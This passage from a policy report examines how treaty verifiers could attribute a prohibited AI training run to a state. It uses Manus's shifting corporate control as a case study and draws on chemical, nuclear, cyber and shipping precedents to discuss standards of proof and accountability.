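Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as research with little supervision. It runs mainly on Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic. Nobody has accused Manus's developer of a prohibited training run, but the company's home changed several times in two years, which makes it a good test of the different kinds of control.

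Xiao Hong founded Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology in 2022. A year later, the founders set up a Singapore company wholly owned by a Cayman Islands company, according to The Wire China's *Manus, Meta and a Deal That Goes to the Heart* (2026). This offshore structure existed well before Manus launched in March 2025. Manus's privacy policy named the Singapore company, but Caixin's *Chinese AI Startups Look Overseas to Cash In on More Mature Markets* (2025) reported that the Beijing company had launched the product.

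In April 2025, the American investment firm Benchmark led a $75 million funding round for the company, and a Benchmark partner joined its board. The company moved its headquarters to Singapore that summer. The sources are less clear about how many staff moved. UTS (2026), an Australian university, specifically mentions 40 core engineers out of 120 employees, while Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, an analysis by a Chinese disputes lawyer, cites reports that most of the employees in China relocated. By December the company had 105 people in Singapore, Tokyo and California.

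On 29 December 2025, Manus announced that it was joining Meta. Press estimates of the price ranged from $2 billion to $2.5 billion. China's commerce ministry said on 8 January that it would examine whether the deal complied with rules on export controls, technology transfers and outbound investment.

In March, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, reportedly summoned Xiao and co-founder Ji Yichao from Singapore to Beijing. It questioned them and told them they could not leave China, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed in Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). The *Wall Street Journal* described the travel restriction as guidance, not a formal ban. China's foreign ministry said it had no information on the reported ban, according to Caixin's *China Says It Has No Information on Reported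 Exit Ban* (2026).

On 27 April, an NDRC office prohibited the foreign acquisition of Manus and ordered the parties to cancel it (CGTN's *China blocks foreign acquisition of Manus, orders transaction cancellation* (2026)). By June, Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus (Lee's *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (2026)). In August, Tencent and other original shareholders bought the company back, according to the headline of Caixin's *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus* (2026). In October, Manus's parent raised more than $500 million in a round led by the investment firms Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, with Tencent and two other existing investors also taking part (AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026)).

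The tests of control give different answers at each stage:

| Test | Launch, March 2025 | After the move, autumn 2025 | Under Meta, January 2026 | After the buyback, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the top company is registered | Cayman Islands | Cayman Islands | United States | Probably Cayman Islands |
| Headquarters | China | Singapore | Singapore, or the United States for the ultimate parent | Probably Singapore |
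| Voting control | Not public | Not public | United States | Probably China |
| Financial dependence | China for investment, United States for the AI model | Mostly United States | United States | Mostly China for investment |
| Day-to-day direction | China | Singapore | Singapore, perhaps with orders from the United States | Probably Singapore |

Some of these answers are uncertain. The Wire China could not establish which company Meta had bought Manus from, so the January column is based on the assumption that Meta controlled the whole group. Voting control in October depends on shareholdings the company has not published. In July, Tencent was in talks to become the largest shareholder (Dina (2026), in *Tencent in talks to become Manus’ largest shareholder*), but the largest shareholder may not hold a majority. Manus was also reportedly considering a joint venture registered in China, which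 could change the first row again.

Sources disagree even about what happened to the Beijing company. *The Manus Decision*, a May 2026 account by the law firm Morgan Lewis, says the original Chinese company had been dissolved as part of the move offshore. But in January, The Wire China found data that still listed Xiao as the company's legal representative and second-largest shareholder. A verifier would need a dated register extract covering the days of the run, because a later summary could be wrong or out of date.

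The table also leaves out China's power to undo the sale. In late 2025, Manus had its headquarters in Singapore and an American investor on its board. Yet a few months later, Beijing could apparently keep its founders from leaving and force Meta to give the company up. All the founders were still Chinese citizens, and the early research had taken place in China. Beijing's order referred to "the Manus project", not to shares in a particular company. The lawyer writing for Chambers thinks this means Beijing saw Manus as one continuous technology project, regardless of which companies held it.

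This power does not show that the Chinese government was directing Manus. The company had turned down Chinese officials' requests for meetings and offers of investment, then agreed to a sale that Beijing opposed, which are good signs that it was independent. If Manus had trained a prohibited model in autumn 2025, China's influence would have supported accusing Beijing of failing to prevent the run, but not of ordering it. After April 2026 the company's independence is harder to judge, because its managers know what can happen if they defy Beijing.

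Morgan Lewis points out that when one government asserts authority over a company that has moved, it gives other governments evidence that the company never really left. China would now find it awkward to deny any influence over Manus. Other Chinese developers may soon become easier to classify. Moonshot AI and StepFun are among those considering giving up their overseas holding structures, according to a report cited in Semafor's *Singapore washing isn't over*.

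### Following the people and the code

If a project can move between companies, the verifier has to follow its staff and its code. A code repository keeps a history of who changed each file and when. In Git, the most common system, users enter their own names and their computers supply the time, so an engineer can easily record a change under a colleague's name. The server's record of which account uploaded the change is harder to fake. The software that assigns chips to jobs also records which account started the run.

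These records may identify the engineer who started the training run, but that engineer probably did not decide to break a treaty. To find out who did, the verifier has to trace the order back through the task list, the manager's messages and the budget approval.

Employment contracts can be misleading about who gives the orders. Many companies hire foreign staff through a local payroll firm, which is the legal employer but gives no instructions. The engineers in the running case might have contracts with such a firm in the staff state but take orders from a manager in the home state. Their performance reviews would show who that manager was.

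Travel records can connect staff to a data center. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in June 2025 that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia, each carrying 15 hard drives of training data for an AI model. Their Chinese employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips there. Customs and flight records from such a trip would be good evidence of who was training the model, but not of any role for the Chinese government, because private companies routinely send engineers abroad.

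Nationality is even weaker evidence. According to the think tank MacroPolo, about 38 percent of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their undergraduate degrees in China, slightly more than had earned them in the United States. A team with many Chinese members could therefore belong to almost any large American laboratory. Where staff work mostly depends on visas, family and where the company has an office.

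Nationality affects which government can put pressure on someone, as the Manus founders learned. China's National Intelligence Law also requires citizens to support intelligence work. But the verifier would still need evidence that officials used this power to cause the run.

### Getting people to talk

Large AI projects have many potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues counted 287 listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, figures that exclude many others who might notice a violation, such as data center staff. They suggest letting employees confidentially check some of their employer's declarations, meet regularly with the verifier in person, and report anonymously, perhaps for a reward. Scher and colleagues would also use interviews and whistleblowers to enforce their draft's limits on AI research.

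The chance of a leak depends heavily on how many people know the secret. If each person has an independent 2 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is:

- 287 people: 1 − 0.98^287 ≈ 99.7 percent
- 10 people: 1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 18 percent
- 2 people: 1 − 0.98^2 ≈ 4 percent

The 2 percent figure is invented, and colleagues' decisions are not really independent. But a run on 2,000 chips might need only ten people, and perhaps only two of them would know that a ministry had asked for it. Whistleblowers are therefore more likely to reveal that the run took place than to reveal which government was behind it.

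AI may further reduce the number of witnesses by taking over engineering work. Baker and colleagues think some people will probably remain as managers and data center staff, and suggest that developers might also have to train AI systems that work as engineers to report violations. A government that controlled the training could leave that behavior out, but some people would have to know it had done so.

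Interviews can help even when staff want to keep the secret, because they may contradict each other. Interviewers should speak to staff separately and at about the same time, and ask narrow questions such as who decided the size of the training run. Better lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues advise against developing them because governments could abuse them.

Witnesses are harder to protect when the firm, compute and staff are in different states. An engineer in the staff state may have signed a secrecy agreement under the home state's law and worked on data stored in a host state, and may have parents in a fourth country. Whistleblower protection in the staff state would not stop the home state from prosecuting the engineer for revealing state secrets, or from questioning the parents. A treaty should make reports to the international body legal in every member state and offer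 witnesses and their families somewhere safe to live.

Even then, an engineer who fears a government may well refuse to talk. In 2002, the UN Security Council gave weapons inspectors the right to interview Iraqis in private and to take them and their families abroad for interviews. By 7 March 2003, the inspectors had asked 38 people for private interviews. Only 10 had agreed on the inspectors' terms, and none of those interviews had taken place abroad.

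Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without a suspect's cooperation. They might intercept an order or recruit an official who saw it, so they are the most likely source of direct evidence against a government. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies. But other states have difficulty checking such evidence, and the source may be lying. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States relied on an Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, for claims about mobile biological weapons laboratories. He had invented the claims, and German intelligence had kept American officers from questioning him.

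### Signs of a government project

A verifier without a direct order to look at would have to weigh less conclusive signs:

| Sign | How it could mislead | What to look for in the running case |
|---|---|---|
| An official described the run before it began | Somebody forged the message, or the official was acting privately | A message giving the model's size, dated before the rental contract |
| Public money matches the bills | The company received an ordinary subsidy | Ministry payments just before each installment to the front firm |
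| A state-appointed director approved the spending | The director saw only a line for computing | Board papers that describe the model |
| Military or intelligence staff worked on the run | They were on loan or had second jobs | Officials who could start or stop the training |
| A state agency received the model first | It bought or seized the model afterward | A delivery agreement signed before the run |
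| The run had no commercial purpose | Start-ups often spend money on experiments | A $2.2 million run with no product plan or potential customer |
| The government protected the company after a warning | It wanted to protect jobs or avoid embarrassment | Home state officials who refuse to hand over the company's files |

Several signs of a government project may have the same innocent cause. If a government fund owns 1 percent of the developer, appoints one of its directors and introduced it to two engineers from a defense laboratory, all three facts could follow from one ordinary investment. A message from a ministry specifying the model to be trained would be stronger evidence than all three together.

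A lack of signs of state involvement is also hard to interpret. In the original running case, no official appears in the records, so a private decision is the simplest explanation. But a government that wanted to stay hidden could have produced the same records by asking a trusted executive in person and paying later through an unrelated contract.

### What would settle the dispute

To prove who ordered the run, the verifier should connect the account that started the training to an engineer, the engineer's instructions to a manager, and the manager's budget to whoever approved the $2.2 million. If an engineer in the staff state and an accountant in the home state independently named the same executive, the directors' story would be very hard to believe.

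A case against the home state's government requires evidence from before or during the training that links an official to this particular run. The best evidence would be an order together with a record its author did not control, such as a bank transfer or another person's notes of the meeting where the order was given.

An innocent government cannot prove that no secret order existed, but it can open the ministry's files on the developer, let its officials answer questions, and prosecute the executives. A guilty government might also prosecute a few executives to protect itself, so the verifier should interview the executives as well as the officials, preferably outside the country. If the accuser's only evidence is an intercepted message that it refuses to show anyone, the other parties will have to decide how far to trust the accuser.

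## How much proof is needed, and who decides

An accuser that requires a minister's signed order as proof will let most violations pass, because careful governments don't sign such orders. But if it acts on a rumor, it will sooner or later punish an innocent state, which may retaliate or leave the treaty. A mistaken military strike on a data center could start a war.

The standard of proof, meaning how sure the decision-maker must be before acting, determines which of these mistakes is more common. Lawyers use several standards and rarely put numbers on them.

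| Standard | What it requires | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable grounds to believe | Enough reliable information for a prudent person to believe the charge | International fact-finding missions, and arrest warrants at the International Criminal Court |
| Balance of probabilities | The charge is more likely true than false | Most civil cases in Britain |
| Clear and convincing evidence | The charge is much more likely true than false | Some US civil cases and some international arbitrations |
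| Fully conclusive evidence | The judges are fully convinced | The International Court of Justice, for charges as grave as genocide |

The International Court of Justice applied the strictest of these standards in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), where it had to decide whether Myanmar's forces meant to destroy the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, when they attacked Rohingya villages in 2017. Without direct proof, that intent had to be the only reasonable inference from the evidence. Before the judgment, Opinio Juris' *From Fact-Finding to Fact-Proving at the ICJ* (2026) argued that this approach makes findings of genocide rare by design.

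The judges nevertheless found by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide. AFP reported in *ICJ condemns Myanmar for the genocide of the Rohingya* (2026) that this was the court's first such finding against a state. The majority was "fully convinced", according to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, an online guide to the judgment. The six dissenters accepted that the forces had committed serious abuses, but thought that forced displacement or collective punishment could also reasonably explain them. Klamberg (2026), in *The Only Reasonable Inference*, points out that the two sides agreed on the test but disagreed about which inferences the evidence allowed. Judges can therefore reach different conclusions even when a treaty defines its standard of proof precisely.

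In the Bosnian case, the judges required fully conclusive evidence that Serbia had committed genocide, but only "a high level of certainty" that it had failed to prevent genocide. An accuser in a training case might similarly need less proof that the home state neglected its duty than that it directed the run. No court has decided whether a prohibited training run is grave enough to require fully conclusive evidence, so writing both standards into the treaty would be safer.

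### How separate clues combine

Suppose that before seeing any evidence about the home state's government, the verifier puts the odds that the government directed the run at 1 to 4, a probability of 20 percent. All figures in this example are invented.

The developer's bank then shows that a ministry paid the developer just before each rental installment. This is three times as likely if the state directed the run as if it did not. An engineer separately says that a defense official chose the size of the model, which is four times as likely if the state directed the run. If the two clues are independent, the verifier can multiply the odds by each figure in turn:

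- At the start: 1 to 4, or 20 percent
- After the bank records: 3 to 4, or about 43 percent
- After the engineer's statement: 12 to 4, which is 3 to 1, or 75 percent

Now suppose the engineer also supplied the bank records. A single lie could explain both clues, so the second may add nothing. If the verifier counts only the stronger one, the odds are 4 to 4, or 50 percent. The verifier could regain most of the lost confidence by getting the same records directly from the bank.

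Governments can also honestly disagree. After seeing the same two independent clues, a rival that started at even odds of guilt would reach 12 to 1, or 92 percent, while an ally that started at 1 to 19 would reach 12 to 19, or 39 percent. Publishing the evidence would not settle their disagreement unless it was much stronger. To get from 75 to 95 percent, the verifier would need a third independent clue that was more than six times as likely if the state was guilty than if it was innocent.

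Whether 75 percent confidence in a state's guilt is enough depends on the response. At that level, or odds of 3 to 1, acting makes sense only if punishing an innocent state would be less than three times as bad as letting a guilty one go. Demanding the ministry's files easily meets that test, but bombing a data center probably does not.

### Chemical weapons in Syria

Until 2017, a joint team from the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) identified who had carried out chemical attacks in Syria. Russia, Syria's ally, ended the team's work that year by vetoing its renewal in the UN Security Council. The OPCW's member states have no veto, and in June 2018 they voted 82 to 24 to have the organization name the perpetrators itself. It set up an Investigation and Identification Team, which can name individuals, military units and governments. The new team cannot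 compel anyone to give it evidence, and it cannot rule that a state has broken the Chemical Weapons Convention, because that decision belongs to the member states.

The team's first report (OPCW, 2020) found reasonable grounds to believe that Syria's air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. The team identified the brigade behind the two sarin attacks and thought that such attacks required orders from the highest level, but could not establish who had given them. This mattered little for Syria's responsibility, because an air force brigade is a state organ whoever gives its orders. If a private developer carried out a prohibited training run, the accuser would mainly have to prove that the state had ordered it.

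The team's method would transfer well to AI. According to OPCW (2026), the investigators considered four possible explanations for a 2016 attack on Kafr Zeita, including two in which somebody had staged the scene to blame one side. They also asked whether a rogue unit could have acted alone. They compared 53 witness statements with physical evidence, consulted nine outside experts and simulated more than 40,000 paths that the gas cylinder might have taken. A verifier investigating a training run could likewise start by listing the possible explanations, including that a hostile government paid for the run to frame a rival, and then look for evidence that would tell them apart.

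Russia said the phrase "reasonable grounds to believe" showed that the investigators could not reach a firm conclusion. Any investigative body that uses a modest standard of proof should expect this reply. But the first report also described its conclusions as the only ones that could reasonably be drawn from the evidence, which is close to the language of the International Court of Justice.

The first report was also the first in which the OPCW's own staff formally accused a member of using chemical weapons, according to The Trench's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. The other members suspended Syria's voting rights a year later. Prosecutions were harder to arrange, partly because Russia had blocked attempts in the Security Council to order an International Criminal Court investigation, as Arab News' *Watchdog blames Syria’s air force for deadly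 chlorine attack* reports.

Syria gave the team no access until after President Bashar al-Assad fled in December 2024. In May 2026, the new authorities said they had detained 18 suspects (al-bab's *Syria arrests 18 chemical weapons suspects as Russia mocks renewed investigation efforts* (2026)). A careful finding can therefore be useful years later, but the first finding came three years after the attacks, whereas the training run in this report's running example would be over in 23 days.

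### Nuclear non-compliance

The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly separates the technical work from the ruling. Its inspectors report what they find, and its board of 35 governments votes on whether a state has failed to comply. The board can then report the state to the Security Council.

Under the agency's standard inspection agreement, the board can act if the agency is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion" of nuclear material. The agency does not have to prove that a state diverted material or built a bomb. In 1993, North Korea refused to let inspectors into two sites where they suspected it had hidden nuclear waste. The inspectors already had samples that did not match North Korea's declaration, and the board had seen American satellite images of the sites. The board reported North Korea to the Security Council without waiting to find out what the sites contained.

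The board has also acted on evidence short of certainty. In 2011, the agency concluded that a building in Syria that Israel had bombed four years earlier was "very likely" a nuclear reactor. Syria had cleared the site and stopped cooperating. The board found Syria in non-compliance by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions. Russia and China opposed action in the Security Council, and the council took none.

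War can also follow soon after a formal finding. On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance for failing to explain nuclear material at undeclared sites. Israel attacked Iran the next day. Israel had surely planned the attack before the vote, but a board that rules on such charges has to expect that somebody may use its ruling to justify force.

An AI treaty could borrow the agency's test. In the running example, the international body would report that it could not verify what 2,000 chips had done for 23 days, and the states connected to the chips would have to supply the missing records. That report would give the other parties grounds to act, even though it would not show that any government had ordered the run.

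### Cyberattacks

No common body decides who is responsible for a cyberattack. Each government decides for itself whom to blame, how sure it must be and how much evidence to publish. In February 2018, Britain said that Russia's military was "almost certainly" responsible for NotPetya, a destructive attack that had spread from Ukraine around the world. In British intelligence reports, that phrase means a probability of about 95 percent or more. The United States and other allies also blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. Sanctions followed without any international body testing the evidence.

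In 2015, a UN group of experts from twenty governments, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed that accusations against states should be substantiated. They added that a state is not necessarily behind an operation just because the operation came from its territory or computers. The same principle would protect a host state if a foreign developer rented a data center there for a prohibited training run.

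The norm is voluntary and does not specify who should see the evidence or how strong it must be. Russia wants to make the norm legally binding, according to the national positions that CCDCOE has collected. An AI treaty could require the accuser to show its evidence to a few cleared experts at the international body. They would publish how strong they thought the evidence was without revealing its source.

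### The executive council in the draft treaty

In the draft by Scher and colleagues, a state would have to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that did not resolve the matter, the accuser could take it to the US-Chinese executive council. If the council found a violation, it could require more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions.

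Even this timetable may be too slow. If an accuser complained at the end of the tenth day of the run, the explanation would be due at the end of the fifteenth, about half a day after the run crossed the limit. The accuser should therefore request an inspection when it complains. Once the council approved the inspection, the host state would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in.

The draft requires "credible information" for an inspection and "credible evidence" for Protective Actions, which can include military strikes. It defines neither phrase and sets no standard for ruling that a state has violated the treaty. It says that unauthorized AI development above the treaty's limits "shall be assumed" to aim at superintelligence. An accuser would therefore not have to prove the developer's intent, which is often the hardest part of a case, but the assumption also makes force easier to justify.

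Scher and colleagues accept a low standard because they think one superintelligence could kill everyone. If missing a violation were a thousand times worse than attacking an innocent state, odds of only 1 to 1,000 would justify an attack. But they also say they set the limit below the level at which they expect current methods to produce dangerous AI. A single run of 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP is therefore unlikely to cause the catastrophe they fear, and force against it should require much stronger proof than "credible" suggests.

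### When a council member is the suspect

The council would have to agree unanimously on every ruling and every challenge inspection (a visit to a suspected site at another party's request). If China or the United States were the suspected home state, it could therefore block both, while a small host state such as Malaysia could not. In practice, the treaty would be much stricter for Malaysia than for either of the two states most likely to host or direct a large run.

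The draft partly makes up for this by having both powers run their own verification programs and giving them everything the technical body learns, so neither would need a council ruling to know what the other was doing. Scher and colleagues took this approach from US–Soviet arms control, in which each side checked the other. But the approach can leave a dispute unresolved for years. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a missile that the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned. Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

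An accuser that could not get a ruling might also turn to force, since the draft does not require the council's approval before a Protective Action. The council would review the action afterward, but a member that had ordered a strike could veto any finding against itself.

If the suspected state lost its vote, a council with only two members would leave the accuser as the sole judge, and neither power would sign such a treaty. The council could add members from other regions, but the United States and China would probably still refuse to let a majority convict them.

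States might accept a weaker rule for inspections. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes within 12 hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in that vote. No state has ever requested one, which suggests that a good procedure is of little use if governments are afraid to use it.

Drafters could also let the technical body publish its factual findings without the council's consent. The work of the OPCW's team shows that such findings can be useful even when a powerful state prevents punishment. Under the current draft, though, either council member could veto the technical body's decisions, and the council could recall its head. The investigators would need fixed terms and their own budget before anyone would trust a report that cleared one of the two powers.

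### Whether refusal counts as evidence

Baker and colleagues note that a verifier could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, or a treaty could make refusal itself a violation.

The International Court of Justice has been more cautious about drawing conclusions from a state's refusal to hand over evidence. In *Corfu Channel*, Britain withheld its naval orders as secret, and the judges drew no conclusion against it. In the Bosnian case, Serbia blacked out parts of its defense council's minutes, and the judges declined to order it to produce the full versions. The accuser still has to prove its case. Just Security, an online law journal, explains that the court does not have to accept an accusation even if the accused state offers no evidence at all.

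A refusal to admit inspectors, like a provider's silence, is weak evidence of guilt if innocent parties often do the same. Suppose 90 percent of guilty governments would refuse, but only 30 percent of innocent ones. A refusal would then be three times as likely from a guilty government, and would raise the earlier 3 to 1 odds of guilt to 9 to 1, or 90 percent. If 60 percent of innocent governments would refuse because the building also held military secrets, the odds would rise only to 4.5 to 1, or about 82 percent.

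Inferring guilt from obstruction can fail badly, as it did in Iraq. Saddam Hussein's government obstructed weapons inspectors for years, and many governments concluded that it was hiding chemical and biological weapons. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators found no stockpiles. They concluded that Saddam had wanted Iran to believe Iraq might still have such weapons.

Inspectors can make a refusal more informative by removing the innocent reasons for it. They could offer to let the host cover unrelated equipment, or to send a team from countries it trusts. The verifier should also find out who is refusing. If the developer withholds its training code and the home state takes the developer to court, the refusal is weak evidence against the government.

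Making refusal to cooperate a separate violation avoids much of this guesswork. The judges in the Myanmar case found that the state had broken their 2020 order to preserve evidence, according to IIMM's *ICJ*, a summary by the UN's investigators for Myanmar. A treaty could similarly penalize a state for closing a data center to inspectors or letting a developer delete its logs after a warning. The penalty should be heavy enough that a guilty state could not gain by refusing, but the finding should not include a claim that the state ordered the run.

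### Acting on ambiguous findings

When evidence is unclear, a verifier has options between doing nothing and declaring a state guilty. Baker and colleagues suggest five responses, each more severe than the last.

The mildest response is a request for clarification, preferably through a permanent commission of experts from both sides. In the running case, the verifier might ask why two supposedly separate projects exchange large files every hour. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the verifier can open a focused investigation of the two sites, with more interviews and more frequent checks of the chips. Because an investigation is expensive and inconvenient, honest operators also have a reason to keep clear records.

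**More intrusive checks** come next. Baker and colleagues propose automated tests that would normally reveal little more than whether a project complied, to protect trade secrets. If doubts remained, the tests could reveal more, and eventually the verifier's own staff could read the developer's code. A company will resist this, because a leak could cost it more than any fine.

As an emergency measure, the verifier could demand a temporary shutdown. At $2 per chip-hour, stopping all 2,000 chips in the running case would cost $96,000 a day, which the parties could refund if the run turned out to be lawful. A pause on the tenth day would keep the run below the limit while inspectors compared the code at the two sites. "Reasonable grounds to believe" seems a sufficient standard for a pause this cheap. Stopping 100,000 chips would cost $4.8 million a day, so the verifier should have better evidence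 or order a shorter pause. A shutdown would not stop chips that the verifier has not found.

The last response is a partial penalty, or a full penalty that the parties impose only some of the time. Baker and colleagues consider a state that commits several ambiguous violations, each too doubtful to punish by itself. If four independent cases each had a 50 percent chance of being innocent, the chance that all four were innocent would be about 6 percent. Ignoring each one would let a patient government cheat indefinitely.

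But a partial penalty still punishes some innocent states, and they would object even to a reduced sanction. It would be fairer to use measures that an innocent state could tolerate, such as extra inspectors for a year or a tighter cap on unmonitored chips. The parties could then keep sanctions for cases with clear and convincing evidence, and wait until they were fully convinced before declaring that a government had directed a run.

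## Whether dispersal leaves no state accountable

Every government in the running case might open its files and turn out to be innocent, even though the developer has a prohibited model. The owner state's files would show a lawful lease for the chips, and the staff state's would show a few engineers with laptops and no data center. Each host state's files would show half a run, which is below the ban's threshold. The home state's would show a company whose accounts listed $2.2 million for "computing services".

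Dispersal gives more governments a chance to notice a run, but the developer chooses which governments those are. If each of the five states independently had a 50 percent chance of noticing, all five would miss the run only about 3 percent of the time (0.5^5). If the developer found five states where the chance was 10 percent, all of them would miss it 59 percent of the time (0.9^5). These figures are illustrative, but a developer that can choose states unlikely to notice gets most of the benefit of secrecy without having to deceive anyone very skilled.

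There is no AI treaty on which to test the fear that dispersal leaves no state accountable, but nuclear smugglers and shipowners have been spreading their businesses across countries for decades.

### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan ran Pakistan's uranium enrichment laboratory. As Laufer recounts in *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (2005), he left a Dutch employer in 1975 with contact details for nearly 100 suppliers and copied blueprints for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. He first bought parts for Pakistan and later sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

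Libya's order was spread especially widely. Libya wanted 10,000 centrifuges, each with about 100 parts. In December 2001 Khan's chief lieutenant, the Sri Lankan businessman B.S.A. Tahir, signed a $13 million contract with SCOPE, a Malaysian engineering company, for 25,000 aluminum parts. SCOPE sent them to front companies in Dubai, and its representatives later said they had thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry. A Swiss family of engineers, the Tinners, supplied goods and expertise, and the German engineer Gotthard Lerch helped design pipe systems in South Africa.

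Albright and Hinderstein (2006), in *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts*, report that many of the Khan network's suppliers did not know what they were making. The network looked for countries with enough industry to make the parts but weak export laws or little knowledge of nuclear technology. Salisbury (2018), in *Exploring the use of ‘third countries’ in proliferation networks*, argues that personal connections and a country's level of development were often as important as lax rules. An AI developer would probably choose countries in a similar way, because it needs reliable electricity, fast network links and somebody it trusts. The least regulated country may therefore be of no use to it.

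Intelligence agencies exposed the network. In October 2003, American and British agencies had a German cargo ship, the *BBC China*, diverted to Italy on its way from Dubai to Libya. It was carrying SCOPE's parts for 1,000 centrifuges. The agencies missed other parts from Turkey on the same ship. Libya gave up its weapons program that December and told inspectors what it had bought and from whom, which revealed far more than any supplier country had found out on its own.

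Governments could have acted much earlier. Laufer writes that American officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest Khan, because they wanted to keep watching him.

### Who was punished

| Person | Part in the network | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A. Q. Khan | Led it from Pakistan | Confession on television in 2004, a pardon and several years of house arrest |
| B.S.A. Tahir | Placed orders through Malaysia and Dubai | Four years in Malaysian detention without charge |
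| Gotthard Lerch | Pipe systems for Libya's plant | Five and a half years in Germany, of which he served about two |
| Gerhard Wisser and Daniel Geiges | Worked with Lerch in South Africa | Long prison terms on paper, mostly house arrest in practice |
| Urs and Marco Tinner | Parts and expertise | 50 and 41 months in Switzerland, which they had already served |
| SCOPE's directors | Manufacturing in Malaysia | No prosecution |

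Albright and Rietz's *Closing the Tinners’ Swiss Criminal Case* reports most of these outcomes, and The Express Tribune's *Switzerland sentences three AQ Khan network affiliates* (2012) reports the Tinners' sentences. Only a handful of about 40 publicly named associates were in prison by 2007, according to testimony in the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *A.Q. Khan’s Nuclear Wal-Mart* (2007).

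Dispersal protected them in court as well. German prosecutors sent fifteen requests for help abroad in Lerch's case, and only Switzerland, Liechtenstein and Malaysia cooperated properly. US Consulate Frankfurt's *A.Q. Khan Associate Lerch Avoids Jail Time in Deal* (2008), a diplomatic cable, reports a prosecutor's complaint that even the United States and Britain had answered only partly or not at all. The prosecutors settled, though Lerch had to pay 3.5 million euros, roughly what the network had paid him.

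Under American pressure, the Swiss government secretly ordered the destruction of most of the evidence against the Tinners, who had also worked for the CIA. Prosecutors rebuilt the case from surviving copies, which is a good reason to deposit copies of an AI developer's records with an international body.

The customers bore some consequences. Libya lost its program, and the UN Security Council began imposing sanctions on Iran in 2006. Pakistan, the source of the designs and the first centrifuges, fared better. Within weeks of Khan's confession, the United States lifted its remaining sanctions on Pakistan and announced that it would make the country a "major non-NATO ally", as Roston and D'Souza report in *Despite Khan, Military Ties With Pakistan to Grow*. The United States wanted Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda. John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, said that Khan had acted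 without approval from the top of the government, though he was certain that some officials had taken part and benefited.

Pakistan might still have been responsible even if its leaders had not approved Khan's actions. Khan ran a state laboratory, and a state is responsible for officials who exceed their orders while acting in their official capacity. The harder problem for an accuser was that Pakistan had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it had not broken it. The United States did impose sanctions over the network in 2009, but on 13 individuals and three private companies, according to the State Department's *Designation of A.Q. Khan and Associates for Proliferation Activities* (2009).

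### What Resolution 1540 changed

The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 (2004) less than three months after Khan's confession. It requires every state to outlaw the acquisition or transfer of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by private actors. States must also control exports, re-exports, goods passing through their ports, the financing of such trade and the final users of sensitive goods. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it bind all UN members, whatever treaties they have joined. Pakistan, then a member of the Council, voted for the resolution.

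This avoids much of the argument about attribution. Nobody has to decide whether Khan was working for Pakistan, because Pakistan must now control such exports either way. Malaysia's duty no longer depends on whether SCOPE's managers believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry.

States were slow to carry out Resolution 1540. The United Arab Emirates had no export law of this kind until 2007, according to Malkawi's *Export Control Regulations in the United Arab Emirates* (2019). Malaysia took until 2010, and *Strategic Trade Act 2010*, a background note from its trade ministry (MITI), gives the resolution as the reason for the law. In the meantime, smugglers made more use of Malaysian ports after Dubai tightened its controls, according to NTI, a US nonprofit that works on nuclear security. Tighter controls in one country can thus push smuggling into another, so it matters that the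 resolution covers every state.

By March 2026, 185 states, or 96 percent of UN members, had sent the Security Council a first report on their laws, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026). But a government can file a report without inspecting any containers. The group of experts that supports the work had six members instead of nine, and the United States and Russia were arguing about how closely governments should supervise it.

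Malaysia later used the same 2010 act, which the scandal had prompted, to control exports of advanced AI chips, as Rahmat Lim's *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025) explains. The universal duty to have a working export law therefore helped with a technology that nobody had in mind in 2004.

### Ships under flags of convenience

A ship has the nationality of the state whose flag it flies, and that state is supposed to supervise it. Many owners register their ships under a "flag of convenience", the flag of a country that charges little, asks few questions and has no other connection with them. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40 percent of the world's shipping capacity. Some of these open registries are careful about which ships they register, while others accept almost any ship.

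In 2013, seven West African states asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea what a flag state owes them when its ships fish illegally in their waters. The tribunal answered in April 2015 that illegal fishing by a private ship is not in itself a violation by the flag state. The flag state is liable only if it failed to exercise due diligence, and even frequent illegal fishing by its ships does not prove such a failure. But the flag state must have penalties heavy enough to deter offenders and take away their profits. If another state reports a violation, the flag state must investigate, act where appropriate and report back.

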